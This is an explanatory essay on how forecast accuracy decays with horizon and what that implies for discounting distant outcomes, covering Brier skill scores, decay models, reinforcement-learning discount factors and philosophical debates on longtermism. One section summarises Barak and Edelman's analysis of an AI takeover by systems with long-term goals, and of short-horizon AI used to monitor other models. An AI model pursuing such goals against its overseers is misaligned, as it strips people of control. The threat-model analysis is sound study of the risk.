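# How fast predictability decays, and what that means for long-range planning by AI agents and strategists

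## What predictability is and how its loss over time is measured

Predictability is the extent to which what people know now narrows down what will happen later. It usually falls as they look further ahead, within days for the weather and over decades for a country's population. This affects anyone who plans ahead, including governments, charities and AI agents (programs that choose their own sequence of actions towards a goal). Some planners respond by giving distant outcomes less weight. Others object that an outcome matters just as much however hard it is to foresee. Part of the disagreement depends on how fast predictability falls, which is harder to measure than it may seem.

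In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists how likely various states were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers after the last deadlines had passed. North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists in nuclear proliferation had given it an average probability of 72%, and non-specialists 52%, according to the same team's follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023). The specialists also gave Iran 52%, but Iran did not become a declared nuclear power.

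Suppose that an official in 1997 had to split a budget between a programme that would pay off within five years and a defence system that would be useful only if North Korea had the bomb in 2022. The official knows less about 2022 than about 2002, but the 72% probability already accounts for the 28% chance that the system will be useless. Should the official discount the system's payoff further, simply because it is hard to predict 25 years ahead?

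### Scoring a forecast

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, so a forecast made in 1997 about 2022 has a horizon of 25 years. Most researchers measure accuracy with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 72% on a North Korea question where the event occurred scores (0.72 − 1)² ≈ 0.08, and a forecast of 52% on an Iran question where it did not occur scores (0.52 − 0)² ≈ 0.27. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

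A score means little without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a baseline, a forecast that needs no special knowledge, such as the long-run average, "no change", or the base rate (how often events of that kind happen). Skill is then the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ baseline's error)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1. Forecasts no better than the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse ones go negative. The meteorologist who devised the score supplied a convenient example. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took ten actual rain forecasts and got a score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 55%. (Brier's original scale ran from 0 to 2, so both scores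 would be half as large today, but the ratio stays the same.)

Forecasts can also be judged by their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred occasions and the event follows on about seventy of them, her forecasts are well calibrated. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed old long-range forecasts, points out that anyone can appear impressively calibrated by giving 50% to a series of fair coin flips. Such forecasts lack resolution, the ability to separate cases where the event will happen from cases where it will not.

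The Brier score combines all of this. If p is the base rate, then

Brier score = miscalibration + p(1 − p) − resolution

where p(1 − p) is the score of a baseline that states the base rate every time. For the nuclear questions, Tetlock and colleagues found miscalibration of 0.002 among the specialists and 0.003 among the others, which is next to nothing in either group. Resolution was 0.046 against 0.023. Practically all of the specialists' advantage lay in telling North Korea apart from places like Sweden.

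### Why raw error misleads across horizons

A Brier score that rises with the horizon does not by itself show a loss of predictability, because the score also depends on how common the events are, through the p(1 − p) term. That term equals 0.25 for an event as likely as not, 0.09 for a one-in-ten event, and about 0.01 for a one-in-a-hundred event. A forecaster who scores 0.01 on questions about rare catastrophes may know only that they are rare. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists that maintains a guide to scoring methods, warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill. This problem especially affects long-range questions, because so many of them concern wars, collapses and other rare events.

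The choice of questions can therefore change the score considerably. Tetlock asked 42 questions across the two rounds, all about states that might plausibly acquire nuclear weapons. Five of the events he asked about happened within 25 years, giving a base rate of 12% and a baseline score of about 0.10. Had he asked about some 200 states in each round, including Iceland and Fiji, the same five events would have given a base rate near 1% and a baseline score near 0.01, and everyone would have looked far more accurate.

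When a question asks whether something will happen *by* a certain date, the horizon also changes the base rate directly. If an event has a constant and independent chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. The same yearly risk gives 4.9% over 5 years and 95.1% over 300 years. The baseline's Brier score is 0.047 at 5 years, 0.23 at 100 years, and 0.047 again at 300 years, because by then the event is nearly certain. The error of a forecaster who knew only the yearly rate would therefore rise and then fall as the horizon lengthened, even though their knowledge stayed the same.

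The nuclear forecasts show how far the two measures can diverge on real data. The skill column is computed from the published scores.

| Horizon | Questions where the change happened | Brier score, always stating the base rate | Brier score, specialists | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

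The specialists' raw error was two and a half times as large at 25 years as at five, but their skill was about zero at five years and substantial at 25. The five-year row deserves little trust because it rests on a single event, Pakistan's tests of 1998, and given the rounding alone, the skill could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about a third. The drop from 0.67 to 0.50 is more reliable, but it still depends on four events in one row and five in the next. The baseline is also demanding because it uses frequencies that nobody could have known in advance.

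One way around the problem is to compare forecasts made at different times on the same question. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, does this with data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, two websites where users post probabilities for future events. On both sites, forecasts on a given question were more accurate when made closer to its resolution date. Across different questions, the link between shorter range and higher accuracy was unclear on Metaculus and absent on PredictionBook. This is roughly what we would expect if people ask easier questions about the far future than about next month.

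### Three shapes of decay

The way forecast error grows with the horizon varies by domain. Three simple patterns describe many cases, and how far ahead it is worth looking depends heavily on which one applies.

**Exponential growth up to a ceiling.** In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a small error e₀ in the starting measurements multiplies by a constant factor per unit of time, so that after a time h it is about e₀·e^(λh), where λ is the growth rate. The error levels off at a ceiling E, the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, and the forecast is then no more useful than the long-run average. Reaching the ceiling takes roughly ln(E/e₀)/λ. An error that starts at 1% of the ceiling and doubles every two days reaches it in about 13 days. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely delays this by only a little under seven days, and each further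 tenfold improvement adds the same amount.

The typical error in forecasting a random walk grows with the square root of time. Each value in a random walk equals the last one plus an independent random step, so the variances of the steps add up. After h steps the error variance is h·σ², where σ is the standard deviation of one step, and the typical error is σ√h. Looking four times as far ahead doubles the error. The error grows without limit because the series has no long-run average to return to.

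That last feature makes it hard to say how predictable a random walk is. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, compare a forecast with a longer-range forecast of the same series. Their measure is 1 minus the ratio of the expected loss at horizon j to the expected loss at a distant horizon k. For a random walk and squared errors, this equals 1 − j/k, so with k set at 40 quarters, predictability is 90% one year ahead and 50% five years ahead. But the best possible forecast of a random walk is "no change", so anyone who uses "no change" as the baseline will find zero skill at every horizon. Both results are correct, because the first measures how much today's value helps to predict the future and the second measures whether any forecast can improve on today's value. Diebold and Kilian accordingly treat predictability as a matter of degree that depends on the horizon and on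 how errors are measured.

**A gradual slide to the long-run average.** Many series wander but tend to come back. The simplest model keeps a fraction ρ of this year's deviation from the average and adds a random shock:

Y(t+1) = ρ·Y(t) + shock

Here Y is the deviation from the long-run average, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the yearly persistence. The best forecast h years ahead is ρ^h·Y(t), which shrinks towards the average as h grows. It misses the shocks that arrive in between. A shock from s years before the target date has faded to ρ^s of its size by then, so if each shock has variance v, the error variance is

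v·(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ^(2(h−1))) = v·(1 − ρ^(2h))/(1 − ρ²)

The variance of the series itself is the same sum with infinitely many terms, v/(1 − ρ²). Dividing the forecast's error variance by this gives 1 − ρ^(2h), the share of the variance that the forecast fails to explain. The share it does explain, ρ^(2h), is also its skill measured against the long-run average.

With persistence ρ = 0.9, the predictable share is 81% at one year, 35% at five years and 12% at ten, a half-life of about 3.3 years. Small differences in persistence can change the half-life greatly. It is over 34 years at ρ = 0.99 and six months at ρ = 0.5.

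The skill measured for the same series also depends on the baseline. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, a paper on weather forecasting, reports general agreement that the baseline should be the most accurate naive method. ("Climatology" is the long-run average, and "persistence" here means a forecast of no change.) With ρ = 0.9, "no change" is more accurate than the long-run average for the first six years and less accurate afterwards. One year ahead, the best forecast has a skill of 81% against the average but only 5% against "no change". Ten years ahead, its skill is 12% against the average and 33% against "no change". A researcher who used only "no change" as the baseline would wrongly conclude that forecasters do better at longer horizons.

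None of these numbers marks the point where predictability ends. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) defines that limit as the last horizon at which a forecast's error variance is still smaller than the variance of the series itself. Some series reach the limit abruptly. If this year's value depends only on last year's value of some other, purely random quantity, then forecasts are informative one year ahead and worthless at two. In the sliding series, predictability fades gradually, since ρ^(2h) never reaches zero. At 20 years and ρ = 0.9 it is 1.5%, which is too small to detect in a few decades of data. The predictability limit in that kind of series therefore depends on how much data and what methods the forecaster has.

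### Discounting, and what looks like it

Designers of AI agents often build a weighting of time into the agent's objective. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets this weighting. A reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t. The weights on all the steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Steps beyond the horizon still count, and with γ = 0.9 they carry about 35% of the total weight.

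The same form of weighting can arise even if nobody prefers early rewards to late ones. Suppose a benefit lasts until something such as a war or a change of government destroys it, and the risk of this is a constant r per year. If we divide each year into n equal slices, the benefit survives one slice with probability 1 − r/n and t years with probability (1 − r/n)^(nt), which approaches e^(−rt) as n grows. A benefit that would be worth V at time t therefore has an expected value of V·e^(−rt), the same value that discounting at a yearly rate r would give. At 1% a year, the factor is 37% after a century. A benefit that yields one unit a year while it survives has an expected total of 1/r, here 100 units, which matches the effective planning horizon of an agent with γ = 0.99.

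Intuition is a poor substitute for this calculation. Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts people may use to judge a risk over a long period. If the risk is 1% a year, they may add up the yearly figures and conclude that disaster is certain within a century, or average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is 1%.

Pure time preference means giving an outcome less weight only because it comes later, regardless of how likely it is. A planner with a pure time preference of 1% a year and a planner who sees a 1% yearly risk of losing the benefit will make the same choices until the risk changes. If a treaty or a better lock cuts the risk to 0.1% a year, the second planner raises the weight on a benefit a century away from 37% to 90%, while the first planner's time preference stays at 1% a year. The risk also depends on the benefit, so a vaccine recipe and a trade agreement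 can have quite different rates, whereas pure time preference applies equally to everything.

Horizon discounting is a separate practice that gives distant outcomes less weight because they are hard to predict. The official with the North Korean forecast might reasonably suspect that 25-year probabilities are overconfident. But as skill disappears, the best forecast moves to the baseline, not to zero. This correction lowers North Korea's 72% towards the 12% base rate, but it raises the probability for Taiwan, which the specialists put at 1%. A discount factor can only reduce, so it is at best a rough substitute for this kind of doubt.

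### Predicting events and predicting effects

So far this section has discussed predicting events, but a decision also requires predicting what difference an action would make. The political scientist Paul Poast made this criticism to Tetlock's team, who largely accepted that a policymaker may be interested to hear that Iran has, say, a 30% chance of going nuclear, but would find it far more useful to know how easing or tightening sanctions would change that chance.

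The ability to predict events and the ability to predict effects can decay at different speeds, even in the simple series above. Adding one unit to a random walk today, with the later steps unchanged, makes every future value one unit higher than it would have been, even though the value itself becomes harder to predict with each step. In the sliding series with ρ = 0.9, the added unit shrinks to 0.59 after five years and 0.35 after ten. In a chaotic system, a nudge eventually changes almost everything, but past a certain point nobody can predict in which direction, and the *expected* difference may be zero.

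## The case for giving distant outcomes less weight

If nobody can tell whether an action will make the distant future better or worse, it may seem pointless to consider that future when choosing. The English philosopher G. E. Moore made a version of this argument in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He judged actions by their total results, and he accepted that those results continue through an infinite future. But he thought our causal knowledge "utterly insufficient" to tell us how the effects of two actions will differ, except over a fairly short period. He wrote that nobody choosing rationally would rely on a forecast that reached beyond "a few centuries at most", and that people are usually content to secure a balance of good over years, months or days.

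Moore thought ignorance alone does not justify this habit. Suppose a new road does more good than a new school over the next fifty years, and we know nothing about the effects of either after that. The later effects could be larger and favour the school. To choose the road, we have to assume that later effects do not usually reverse the balance, which Moore called a "large postulate" that needs a defence. He tentatively argued that as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whichever action we chose, so an action's effects shrink to trivial changes spread over a wide area. Moore admitted that he had not proved this. Without a proof, he thought, we have no rational ground for calling one action even probably right and another wrong.

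In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) describes Moore's passage as a concise, though unintended, statement of that challenge. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on our effects on the very distant future. The challenge is that we may be unable to predict those effects well enough for them to guide us.

There are two ways to defend Moore's postulate. The difference in value between two actions is N + F, where N is the near-term part and F is the far-future part. Moore relied on effects fading, which would make F small enough to ignore. Many later writers have relied instead on effects being unpredictable. Even if F is large, a planner can ignore it if it is as likely to be negative as positive, because its expected value is then about zero.

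### Radical Skepticism about long-range forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues use "Radical Skepticism" for the view that long-range political forecasting is futile. They oppose this view and deliberately state it in a pure form, but they cite writers who come close to it, such as Nassim Taleb and Mark Blyth.

The view rests on four linked reasons. Complex societies are so sensitive to their starting conditions that a trivial event can change the course of history. Our measurements are too crude, and the world too noisy, for anyone to detect these small events, let alone predict them. Once history has changed course, nobody can tell whether stabilising forces will reverse the change or self-reinforcing ones will amplify it. If some people still seem better than others at predicting the distant future, the simplest explanation is luck.

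Each reason answers an objection to the others. Sensitivity to small events would be less of a problem if we could measure them. If we knew that stabilising forces usually outweigh disturbances, we could forecast a return to the long-run average without tracking each one. Luck can explain forecasters who seem to be counterexamples. If a thousand people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right.

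A sceptic can explain the nuclear specialists' good 25-year forecasts in the same way. Their preconceptions happened to fit that period, and any attentive newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. The specialists also thought a nuclear war before 2022 was less likely than the non-specialists did, so they would have scored worse on that question if one had occurred.

Sceptics of this kind worry more about false reassurance than about missed chances to improve foresight. A government with a confident forecast of peace, for example, might neglect precautions it would have taken if it had admitted its ignorance. Tetlock and colleagues complain that the position is hard to test, because its defenders can dismiss any successful forecast as an outlier (they make a similar complaint about their own side). They suggest that sceptics commit to a bet, for instance that expertise gives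 no advantage on forecasts beyond five years.

Radical Skepticism alone does not show that distant outcomes should count for less, since a planner without skilful forecasts can still use the base rate. An argument that poor forecasts justify a lower weight has to be about the effects of actions rather than about events.

### Why few choices may have large predictable effects

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this argument in *The scope of longtermism*, which he first circulated in 2021 and later revised. He asks how many decisions depend on the long-term future, and looks for cases where the expected long-term benefits of the best option are larger than the expected short-term effects of any option. He accepts that such cases exist, but gives three reasons to think they are much rarer than many longtermists suppose.

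He calls one of these "rapid diminution". Almost any action could have very large long-term effects, but the probability of such effects may fall faster than their size grows. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the size of an effect makes it a hundred times less likely. Each step then adds a tenth as much to the expected value as the step before, so the largest effects hardly matter. If each tenfold increase made the effect only five times less likely, the largest effects would dominate the calculation.

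Thorstad expects the probabilities to fall quickly because most actions have little lasting effect. He cites research on the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, which gives some support to Moore's idea that effects fade. Half a century later, economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have also reported some very persistent effects, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa most affected by the slave trade. Thorstad replies that such findings are few and often disputed, and that most of them concern events whose short-term effects were also huge.

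Thorstad's other argument about effects, which he calls washing out, concerns whether they are good or bad. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, but might just as easily crash into her chief opponent. Rome's sack of Carthage shaped Western civilisation, but whether for better or worse is still hard to say. Thorstad argues that if we know nothing about an action's long-run effects, we should start by treating good and bad effects of the same size as equally likely. The baseline for effects is therefore zero, unlike the base rate for events, so doubt about a forecast should pull our estimate towards zero.

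Thorstad shows how this works with a model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Let σ_U² be the variance of our starting estimate of the effect, and σ_ε² the variance of the error in a forecast of it. If the forecast puts the effect at s, our new estimate should be D·s, where

D = 1/(1 + σ_ε²/σ_U²)

Suppose the starting estimate has a standard deviation of 100 lives, and we forecast that a programme will save 100 lives. If the forecast's error also has a standard deviation of 100, then D is 1/2 and we should expect the programme to save 50 lives. If the error has a standard deviation of 1,000, then D is 1/101 and we should expect the programme to save about one life.

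D acts like a discount factor, but it need not shrink by the same proportion each year. If the error variance grows in proportion to the horizon, as in a random walk, and reaches σ_U² at 20 years, then D is 1/2 at 20 years, 1/6 at 100 years and 1/51 at 1,000 years. A constant yearly discount factor that also reached 1/2 at 20 years would fall to 1/32 at 100 years and below 10⁻¹⁵ at 1,000 years. A planner who accepts this case for horizon discounting may therefore have good reason to reject the γ^t weighting that designers commonly give AI agents.

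Thorstad thinks forecasts of long-run value are very noisy. Studies of forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead give mixed results, and hardly anyone has tested forecasts over centuries, which few economists or risk analysts are willing to make. Value also depends on many things at once. It may be fairly easy to predict how many malaria deaths a supply of bed nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population size, economic growth and government spending on health.

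A single exceptional option could make the distant future decisive, even if most actions have negligible expected long-run effects. Thorstad's last argument, option unawareness, is that we usually cannot find such an option. He imagines a donor with $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. There may be seventeen children whose treatment on particular days would greatly improve the course of history, but the donor doesn't know who they are, so the actual choice is between half a dozen charities.

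Thorstad gives asteroid detection as an example of a decision that largely avoids all these problems. The United States has spent about $70 million on the Space Guard Survey, which has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Extinction would certainly persist, astronomers can forecast orbits far ahead, and Congress knew of a workable programme.

Thorstad's figures are one such impact per 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would end humanity, and at least 10¹³ future lives. He puts the cost at about $7 per future life, but this seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact during the century. Including that chance raises the cost to about $42,000, more than the several thousand dollars that good health charities need to save a life today. On the higher population estimates he cites, which go up to 10⁵⁵, the survey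 again costs far less per life than the charities do.

Thorstad doubts that work on engineered pandemics or dangerous AI is in the same position, because the evidence is thinner and the efforts may backfire. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their resources, put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. Thorstad points out that the money may instead have helped fund a company that will develop dangerous systems. He argues that longtermists must show in each instance how such work overcomes these obstacles, but he does not claim to have refuted the case for it.

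In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel goes further, arguing that we cannot justifiably believe that anything we do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years ahead. Suppose a donation can help people that far ahead only through an unbroken chain of causes, and the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century. The chance that it lasts a billion years is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000, which is too small for any plausible number of future people to make up for. He is much less pessimistic about the next thousand years.

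### The argument that long-range planning is not where AI will excel

Computer scientists have made a related argument about what intelligence can achieve, which begins with a general distrust of long-range probabilities. Boaz Barak (2022), in *Why I am not a longtermist*, compares them to readings from an instrument accurate to only one digit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written that lowering existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 10⁻²⁰ would be worth 10²⁰ lives. Barak replies that if we estimate the risk by averaging the answers of a thousand experts, what one of them had for breakfast could shift the result by more than 0.001%, for example by leading that expert to say 7% instead of 5%. That shift would be over 10¹⁵ times as large as the reduction Bostrom describes.

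Barak also objects that nobody can observe whether a small probability has gone up or down, so people who try to reduce one cannot tell whether they are succeeding. He would rather work on things we can measure, such as the number of nuclear warheads, even if they track the danger imperfectly. He advises people to think about the long term but "act and measure in the short term".

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, published later in 2022, Barak and Edelman applied similar reasoning to the fear that AI systems pursuing their own goals could overpower humanity. They assume for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields. Their argument depends on the difference between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal is to produce work that others can evaluate on its own merits, such as a program, a scientific paper or a bridge design.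 The bridge design counts as short-term even though the bridge must stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out, such as a plan to maximise a company's value over ten years.

They argue that an AI takeover would require powerful systems with long-term goals that are also much more useful than AI with only short-term goals, at least in several key fields. Otherwise, people could defend themselves with short-term AI. The relevant comparison is therefore between long-term AI and humans assisted by short-term AI.

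Barak and Edelman doubt that long-term AI would have a decisive advantage in that contest, because they think the returns to intelligence diminish as the horizon grows. Sophisticated forecasts beat simple rules by a wide margin at moderate horizons, but further out the accuracy of both falls to the same baseline. In the chaotic series of the previous section, for example, a forecaster with measurements a thousand times more precise could predict only about 20 days further ahead. Barak and Edelman believe companies and countries are chaotic in a looser sense, partly because they involve so many people who are themselves hard to predict.

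Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two imaginary ways of running a company. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and suggests some of its own, but humans decide. The adviser can explain each suggestion by pointing to a result that humans can check, such as gaining market share by selling a product at a loss. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy too complicated to explain, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because of millions of possible continuations. The strategy works only if the company keeps following it, so the board has to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman think such strategies work in chess because the game is predictable enough, but that chance events would usually upset them in the real world. They concede that an AI might have superhuman intuitions it could not explain, but saw no evidence for this in the successes of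 deep learning up to 2022.

They also look at which human jobs attract people with high cognitive scores. Their figures come from a study of Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
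| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Executives and politicians make the longest-range decisions and earn the most, yet on average they score below doctors, economists and lawyers. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. Given how much companies pay executives, they think it unlikely that companies are wrong not to hire cleverer ones. However, the gap between lawyers and the heads of large firms is very small, and executives' average score rises with firm size.

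Barak and Edelman also expect developers to train powerful AI mostly on short-term objectives, partly because reinforcement learning becomes harder as rewards move further away. They do not expect such training to produce long-term goals unless those goals also help with the short-term objective. The language model GPT-3, for instance, learned to predict one word (or part of a word) at a time. It could have made a long text very predictable by repeating "blah" endlessly, though its first few predictions would have been bad. It did not, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

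They conclude that people aided by short-term AI could probably hold their own against long-term AI. They recommend more work on equally powerful systems restricted to short horizons, which could also monitor other AI and protect computers against hacking. They present their claims as more likely true than false, and concede that training on short tasks could accidentally produce long-term goals.

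Barak, who now has roles at both OpenAI and Harvard, still writes about these risks. His *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) begins by claiming that AI safety will not be solved on its own. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up* (2026), he asks how AI could go badly wrong by 2030, or perhaps 2035 or 2040. In a later online comment, he compares the AI systems he uses to many employees who can check on one another, rather than one "super employee". He writes that this would change if models began to show the same persistent long-term goals in every role, including when they monitor other models. He wants developers to test for such goals, and he thinks it would be a bad idea to deploy a model as one entity that talks to everyone and has access to the full context.

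### Three separate conclusions

These authors all doubt that we can see far ahead, but they do not all draw the same conclusion. Barak says that we should care less about very distant events, especially those we cannot observe. Moore considered any permanent difference relevant to the choice, and Schwitzgebel says explicitly that he is not denying that the far future matters. Thorstad's argument lowers our estimate of what an action will achieve without lowering the value of the people it might help.

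Most of these writers could accept planning less far ahead, though with different exceptions. Thorstad makes an exception for asteroid detection, and Barak supports it too, along with seed banks and vaccine research.

Only Barak and Edelman propose building AI systems that do not pursue distant goals. Someone who cares as much about the year 3000 as about next year could agree with them, since an AI with the wrong long-term goals might destroy everything of value before then.

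Suppose engineers establish that a nuclear waste store will leak in 300 years unless someone reinforces it now. A person who cares less about distant outcomes may decide that the repair is not worth the money. A person who only distrusts long-range forecasts should pay for it, because this forecast is reliable. A person whose only concern is to keep AI from pursuing distant goals could let an AI system design the repair, provided that engineers can check the design before construction begins.

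## The case for giving distant outcomes full weight

Suppose the engineers in the nuclear waste example are 60% sure that the store will leak in 300 years. A planner can therefore count 60% of the harm the leak would do. The planner might then reduce the figure further because 300 years is a long way to look ahead. Derek Parfit argued against this further reduction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The 60% already accounts for doubt about the leak, and if the leak does happen, it matters as much in 300 years as it would next year.

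### Parfit's reply to the argument from probability

Parfit objected to the social discount rate, which reduces the importance of future benefits and harms by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. He accepted adjusting sums of money for inflation, but many economists also discounted people's welfare, and some writers had seriously proposed discounting deaths from nuclear waste. One of the six arguments he found for such discounting was the "argument from probability", which holds that remote effects should count for less because they are less likely to occur.

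He replied that this conflates two questions. The first is whether predictions about the further future are less likely to be correct, and often they are. The second is whether we may give a correct prediction less weight because it concerns the further future. Answering yes to the first gives us no reason to answer yes to the second.

At a discount rate of 5%, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, a conclusion he called outrageous. (The true factor is about 300 million, and it passes a billion after about 425 years.) Someone might believe that doctors will have found a cure for radiation sickness by then, making an escape of radiation far less likely to kill. A great optimist who thought it a billion times less likely could reasonably ignore the danger. But this belief is about medicine, and the optimist would have to give it up if the evidence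 for a future cure turned out to be poor.

Parfit accepted that we should discount predictions that are more likely to be false, which he called a probabilistic discount rate. He had two objections to discounting for time instead. It misstates what we believe, because we say that remote harms are less important when we mean that they are less likely. It also gives wrong answers, because the chance of error does not grow by a fixed percentage each year.

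Some distant effects are more certain than some near ones. Plutonium-239, a common component of nuclear waste, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so we can be confident that 97% of today's stock will still exist in 1,000 years unless someone destroys it. Nobody can predict next year's uranium price so well. Other predictions become more likely to be true at later dates. If a waste canister will corrode through between 1,000 and 3,000 years from now, it almost certainly won't have leaked by year 100 but almost certainly will have by year 5,000. Yet at a discount rate of 5% a year, a one-in-a-billion chance of a leak in year 100 would outweigh the near-certainty of an equally harmful one in year 5,000.

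These examples rely on physics, but the number of deaths also depends on whether anyone will live near the site and know what is buried there, which is much harder to predict. Parfit's argument only requires that each prediction have its own probability, however low, so it doesn't depend on the distant future being predictable. Thorstad could accept this, since his factor D shrinks an estimate according to how noisy the forecast is, whatever its date. Barak's advice to care less about very distant events is harder to reconcile with Parfit's argument.

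Parfit thought that most of the other arguments for discounting also rested on confusing the passage of time with something that only roughly correlates with it. Suppose a policy will cause genetic deformities, and the government plans to compensate the victims. A deformity in twenty years costs less to compensate than one next year, because the government can invest a smaller sum now and let it grow. If the government can't pay the victims because it will never identify them, this reason no longer applies, but officials who had built it into a discount rate might not notice. People also defend discounting as a way to avoid demanding huge sacrifices from the present generation. Yet applying a discount rate could lead us to prevent a minor catastrophe soon rather than a major one later, even if preventing either would take the same sacrifice.

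In an earlier essay, *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. We often live near the people to whom we owe the most, but nobody proposes that we care less about the effects of our acts "at a rate of n percent per yard". *Against the Social Discount Rate*, his 1992 paper with the economist Tyler Cowen, again rejected discounting for time itself, as distinct from discounting for probability.

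### Counting the same doubt twice

Suppose an agent can take 1 unit of value now or start a project that pays 3 units after 20 steps. At each step there is a 5% chance that something ruins the project. The chance that it survives all 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so its expected value is

3 × 0.95^20 ≈ 1.08

This is slightly more than 1, so the agent should start the project (assuming that it cares only about expected value). Now suppose the agent also multiplies by a discount factor of 0.95 per step, on the ground that the distant payoff is uncertain:

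3 × 0.95^20 × 0.95^20 ≈ 0.39

The agent now refuses because it has counted the same 5% risk twice, as if the chance of ruin were 9.75% per step. It would accept only a payoff above 7.8 units, when 2.8 is enough to justify the risk. For example, it would keep its 1 unit rather than try for a payoff of 7 units, which has an expected value of 2.5.

Either factor of 0.95^20 would give the correct answer on its own. An agent that treated the project as certain to succeed and discounted by 0.95 per step, for example, would get 1.08. It is easy to apply both factors by mistake when they enter at different stages. If a program learns the value of a project by averaging the results of many attempts, the failures have already lowered the average. A designer who then adds a discount factor for the risk of failure counts those failures twice.

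A discount can also misvalue a project when it is the only allowance for risk. Suppose the project is at risk only in the first five steps, perhaps because a rival can't act after that. The project is then worth 3 × 0.95^5 ≈ 2.3 units, but an agent that discounts over all 20 steps will value it at 1.08.

### States that last

Parfit's argument leaves open how often we can predictably affect the distant future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that we sometimes can, and that the choices where we can are the most important we face. Their position, strong longtermism, is that nothing about our present actions matters more than their effects on the far future, meaning everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as a century from now. The paper has since appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and Thorstad.

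"The Case for Strong Longtermism" concedes that far-future effects are usually harder to predict. The expected difference between two actions might therefore shrink so quickly with time that near-term effects dominate. The paper calls this the "washing-out hypothesis" and accepts that it is true of some decisions. But its argument needs only one option whose expected benefits do not wash out, since a society deciding how to spend its money could choose that option.

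To find one, they look for persistent states. A persistent state is a set of conditions that, once the world enters it, has an extremely long expected duration. Suppose the world may soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other. An action that makes the better one more likely then has effects that last as long as the states do.

Suppose an action today raises by one percentage point the chance that the world enters the better of two states. Whichever state it enters has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, after which history would go the same way in either case. After a thousand years, the expected benefit per year is still 37% of its initial level. The total expected benefit over all time is 1% of about 1,000 years, or ten years' worth of the difference between the states. If the states had a 5% chance of ending each year, the total would be only about ten weeks'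 worth.

As the forum post *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* points out, the world could enter some of these states in the near future. The planner in this example has to foresee that entry, not the events of the year 3000. The planner also needs to know which state is better, how long the states are likely to last, and whether the action changes the odds.

Human extinction meets the first two requirements better than anything else. Greaves and MacAskill note that humanity is very unlikely to evolve again, and they assume that people's lives are, on average, well worth living. Survival is less likely to last than extinction, however. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% a year, preventing it once would gain humanity only another 100 years on average. The argument works only if later risks are low, a condition that *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* builds into a model.

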